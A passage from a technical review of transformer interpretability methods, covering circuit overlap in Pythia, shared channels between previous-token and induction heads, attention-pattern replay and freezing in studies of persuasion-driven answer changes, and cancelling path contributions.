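In another experiment, small transformers learned a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. Ablation confirmed in six models that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

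The variation between circuits doesn't prove that Pythia contains several complete routes for copying. Removing one circuit's edges from the model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most 0.44% for the rest. If a complete second route had existed outside the removed circuit, the model should have kept working. The alternative routes seem to share a core. The preprint also notes that the search might be finding different small subsets that all work, and that only ablating several circuits together could show whether the model itself has redundant routes.

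The heads at the core of the mechanism were more stable than most edges. Previous-token heads were overrepresented in the core, and in Pythia-1.4B the core included all 25 heads whose attention showed the induction pattern. A general connection from previous-token heads to induction heads therefore describes what the circuits have in common better than any single list of edges. Cutting all the paths between the two groups at once would test this connection directly.

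Keeping whole heads and removing everything else would not test a diagram of the connections between them, because the diagram could pass even if many of the necessary arrows were missing. Keeping all the outgoing edges of every component in the core, instead of only the core's own edges, raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

### Shared channels

Edges between heads can replace each other if several heads write to the same directions of the residual stream and several later heads read from them. Nine writing heads and seven reading heads can have up to 63 edges between them, but a list of the 16 heads and the directions they use can describe the shared channel. Removing one writer changes the input to all the readers, and another writer can compensate for the loss without a new connection.

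Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, proposed that previous-token heads and induction heads are linked in this way. They tested this in GPT-2 and a range of larger models, using a block of random tokens that appears three times. They selected, on average, nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads per model, then edited the weights in two ways.

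The first edit shuffled $W_{QK}$ among the induction heads, so that each head kept its own $W_{OV}$ but received another head's $W_{QK}$. This changed the probability of the correct tokens only mildly. Replacing the matrices with those of random heads from outside the class lowered that probability a lot. Shuffling $W_{OV}$ among the previous-token heads gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the heads in each class are roughly interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they share a channel. Suppose each induction head reads from its own previous-token head through a private channel. Swapping the $W_{QK}$ matrices of two induction heads also swaps the channels they read from. Each channel still has a reader that copies the token it attends to, so copying continues as long as the new readers come late enough in the model.

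The second edit tests the channel more directly. Song and colleagues stacked the induction heads' $W_{QK}$ matrices and used the singular value decomposition to find the directions these matrices read most strongly. Let the columns of $V$ be the top directions, 50 of the 768 in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the total in the other models. They then edited a quarter of all the heads in the model, in one of two ways:

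$$W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK} V V^T \quad \text{(keep)}, \qquad W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - V V^T) \quad \text{(remove)} .$$

Accuracy fell slightly in the first version, where the keys were restricted to the chosen subspace, but heavily in the second, where they kept everything except that subspace.

The link between the two classes therefore depends on a small part of the residual stream, but its 50 dimensions could hold either one shared channel or seven private channels of seven dimensions each. To settle this, one could find $V$ from half of the induction heads and apply the edit to the other half. If copying survived when the second half could use only the first half's subspace, the two halves would have to share a channel. Song and colleagues' comparison of weights favours sharing, because many pairs of previous-token and induction heads were well aligned, including pairs in distant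 layers. But their alignment score uses only the best-matching direction in each pair, so the heads could share one direction while the rest are private.

More recent work supports a narrow channel, but not necessarily a fully shared one. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing two directions chosen from all heads' weights nearly stopped GPT-2 small from copying. However, pairwise tracing has recovered specific channels in the same model, and three S-Inhibition Heads wrote along different directions in Merullo and colleagues' list task. A later head can read all three directions, so they form a common space, but each sender makes a distinct contribution to it.

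### Replaying and freezing attention patterns

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced information between groups of heads in larger models. They gave four open models multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly, along with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. They then looked for the heads responsible when a model switched to the wrong answer.

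A few "decision heads" copy whichever option they attend to. In Llama-3 8B, restoring the original attention pattern of head 17.24 alone raised the probability of the right answer by 42.1 percentage points. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47.3 points, so the passage affects the answer mainly by changing where the head attends.

To trace the cause further back, Sun and colleagues made a second version of each passage that didn't name the wrong answer. In one, "Christopher Columbus" became "a person". They kept only versions that left the model answering correctly. They patched the output of one earlier attention layer at a time from one version into the other, only at the tokens of the answer options, and tested whether the effect passed through the attention of chosen later heads:

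- For replay, they recorded the attention patterns these heads adopted after the patch, then inserted them into a run without the patch. If the answer changes as much as before, the patterns are sufficient to carry the effect.
- For freezing, they applied the patch but held these heads' patterns at their unpatched values. If the answer no longer changes, the effect depends on the patterns.

Both tests changed attention only at the last token and kept the current run's values. Sun and colleagues applied them to the decision heads, to a set of auxiliary heads from nearby layers, and to both sets together.

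| Model | Decision heads | Auxiliary heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 17.24 | 15.8, 15.11, 17.25, 17.26 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 29.11 | 28.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 18.19 | 18.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.29, 24.31 | none |

The decision heads' patterns carried a substantial part of the effect. The auxiliary heads alone generally carried less, although in Llama there were four of them and only one decision head. The two sets together generally carried more than the decision heads alone, by an amount that varied between models and patching directions, so a list of only the decision heads would leave out part of the route. But Sun and colleagues picked the auxiliary heads by hand for their large effects on the answer, so it isn't surprising that adding them helped. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the two separate effects would show whether the sets carry different parts of the signal or duplicate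 each other.

Sun and colleagues also chose eight earlier heads in each model that attend to the passage, and patched them together. Inserting these heads' outputs from the persuasive version into the version without the name moved the probability of the right answer 12% (Gemma) to 72% (Llama) of the way to its value in the persuasive run. The reverse patch closed 26% (Qwen) to 63% (Gemma) of the gap. In Gemma, much of the persuasion depends on these eight heads, but they produce little of it on their own. To be selected, each head had to move the answer by at least one percentage point when patched alone, so the selection could have missed heads that compensate for each other.

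These results come close to showing a group-level edge, but replay and freezing tested whole layers as senders, and the eight-head patch measured only the change in the answer. Patching the eight earlier heads while freezing the decision heads' attention would measure how much of the eight heads' influence passes through the decision heads.

The channel into the decision heads also appears to be narrow. Sun and colleagues approximated a decision head's $W_{QK}$ with one direction on the query side and one on the key side, so the choice depends on a single number at each option. When they raised this number for one option in Qwen, the model chose that option 89.5% of the time, up from an average of 25%. Adding random perpendicular directions instead had almost no effect. Any earlier head that writes along the key-side direction at an option can influence the choice, so an edge from one such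 head describes only part of what the decision head receives.

### Paths that cancel

A group-level edge near zero can mean that nothing passes between the groups, or that opposite effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, separate the two cases by assigning a number to each path through the network. Let $A_0$ be the input, $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ the activations along one path and $A_L$ the output. The input moves gradually from a baseline to its actual value as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, and the path's contribution is

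$$C_{\text{path}} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A_L}{\partial A_{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A_1}{\partial A_0}\, \frac{\partial A_0}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

Each factor measures how strongly one step responds to the one before. The contributions of all paths add up to the total change in the output, and a group's contribution is the sum over its paths.

Liu and colleagues applied this to a vision transformer that classifies images. They chose two layers with 12 heads each and sorted the paths by whether they went through a head or bypassed the heads in each layer, which gives 144 combinations of an earlier and a later head. For images of pill bottles, some of these head-to-head paths raised the score for the correct class and others lowered it. In several pairs of layers, the positive and negative contributions largely cancelled. The patterns also changed sign between images of the same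 class. Three other classes gave similar results.

These paths were small compared with those that bypassed the heads in at least one of the two layers, so the cancelling effects were not a large share of the model's output. The evidence also comes from an image model, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know what the patterns mean.

Path contributions can't replace the comparison between joint and single effects, because a group's contribution always equals the sum of its edges' contributions. In the four-edge example, symmetry would give each edge a quarter of the output whether any one edge is enough or all four are necessary. Path contributions can still supplement a group-level edge if researchers report the positive and negative totals separately.

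In GPT-2 small, a clustering method based on attention could easily put the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers in one group, because they attend to the same names. Cutting the paths from the S-Inhibition Heads to that group would remove some of both the support for the right name and the opposition to it. These changes would offset each other, so the net effect would understate both. Separating the receiving heads by the sign of their effect avoids this problem.

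### When to return to single edges

A group-level edge that covers every token position can also combine unrelated routes, such as one through the repeated name and another elsewhere in the sentence. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies the positions where each head acts, and contains only 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes a single decision about each edge for all positions, so its results can't rule out routes that differ by position. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by patching only the option tokens and changing attention only at the last token.

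A group's importance also depends on the prompts. Song and colleagues found that removing the 50 strongest induction heads did little harm on ordinary indirect-object sentences, but much more when arbitrary symbols replaced the names. Averaging over both kinds of sentence would hide this difference.

Single edges are more useful when one connection accounts for most of the effect, or when the aim is to change the model. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the keys of only the decision heads (a single head in three of the four models). It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points and left about 95% of the answers to ordinary prompts unchanged. The same kind of correction on random heads in the same layers had a negligible effect. A large group containing the decision heads would have been a less precise target.

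Measuring both levels is practical for groups of moderate size. Each of the 12 edges from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers needs two tests, one that cuts the edge in the intact model and one that restores it while the other 11 are cut, for 24 tests in total. An edge with a large effect in both tests should get its own arrow. If an edge has an effect only when restored, other edges can probably replace it, and if it has an effect only when cut, it probably needs other edges to work. If no edge has an effect in either test but cutting all 12 removes the behaviour, pairs and larger sets should be tested next. Until those tests show an effect, the evidence supports only the arrow between the groups.
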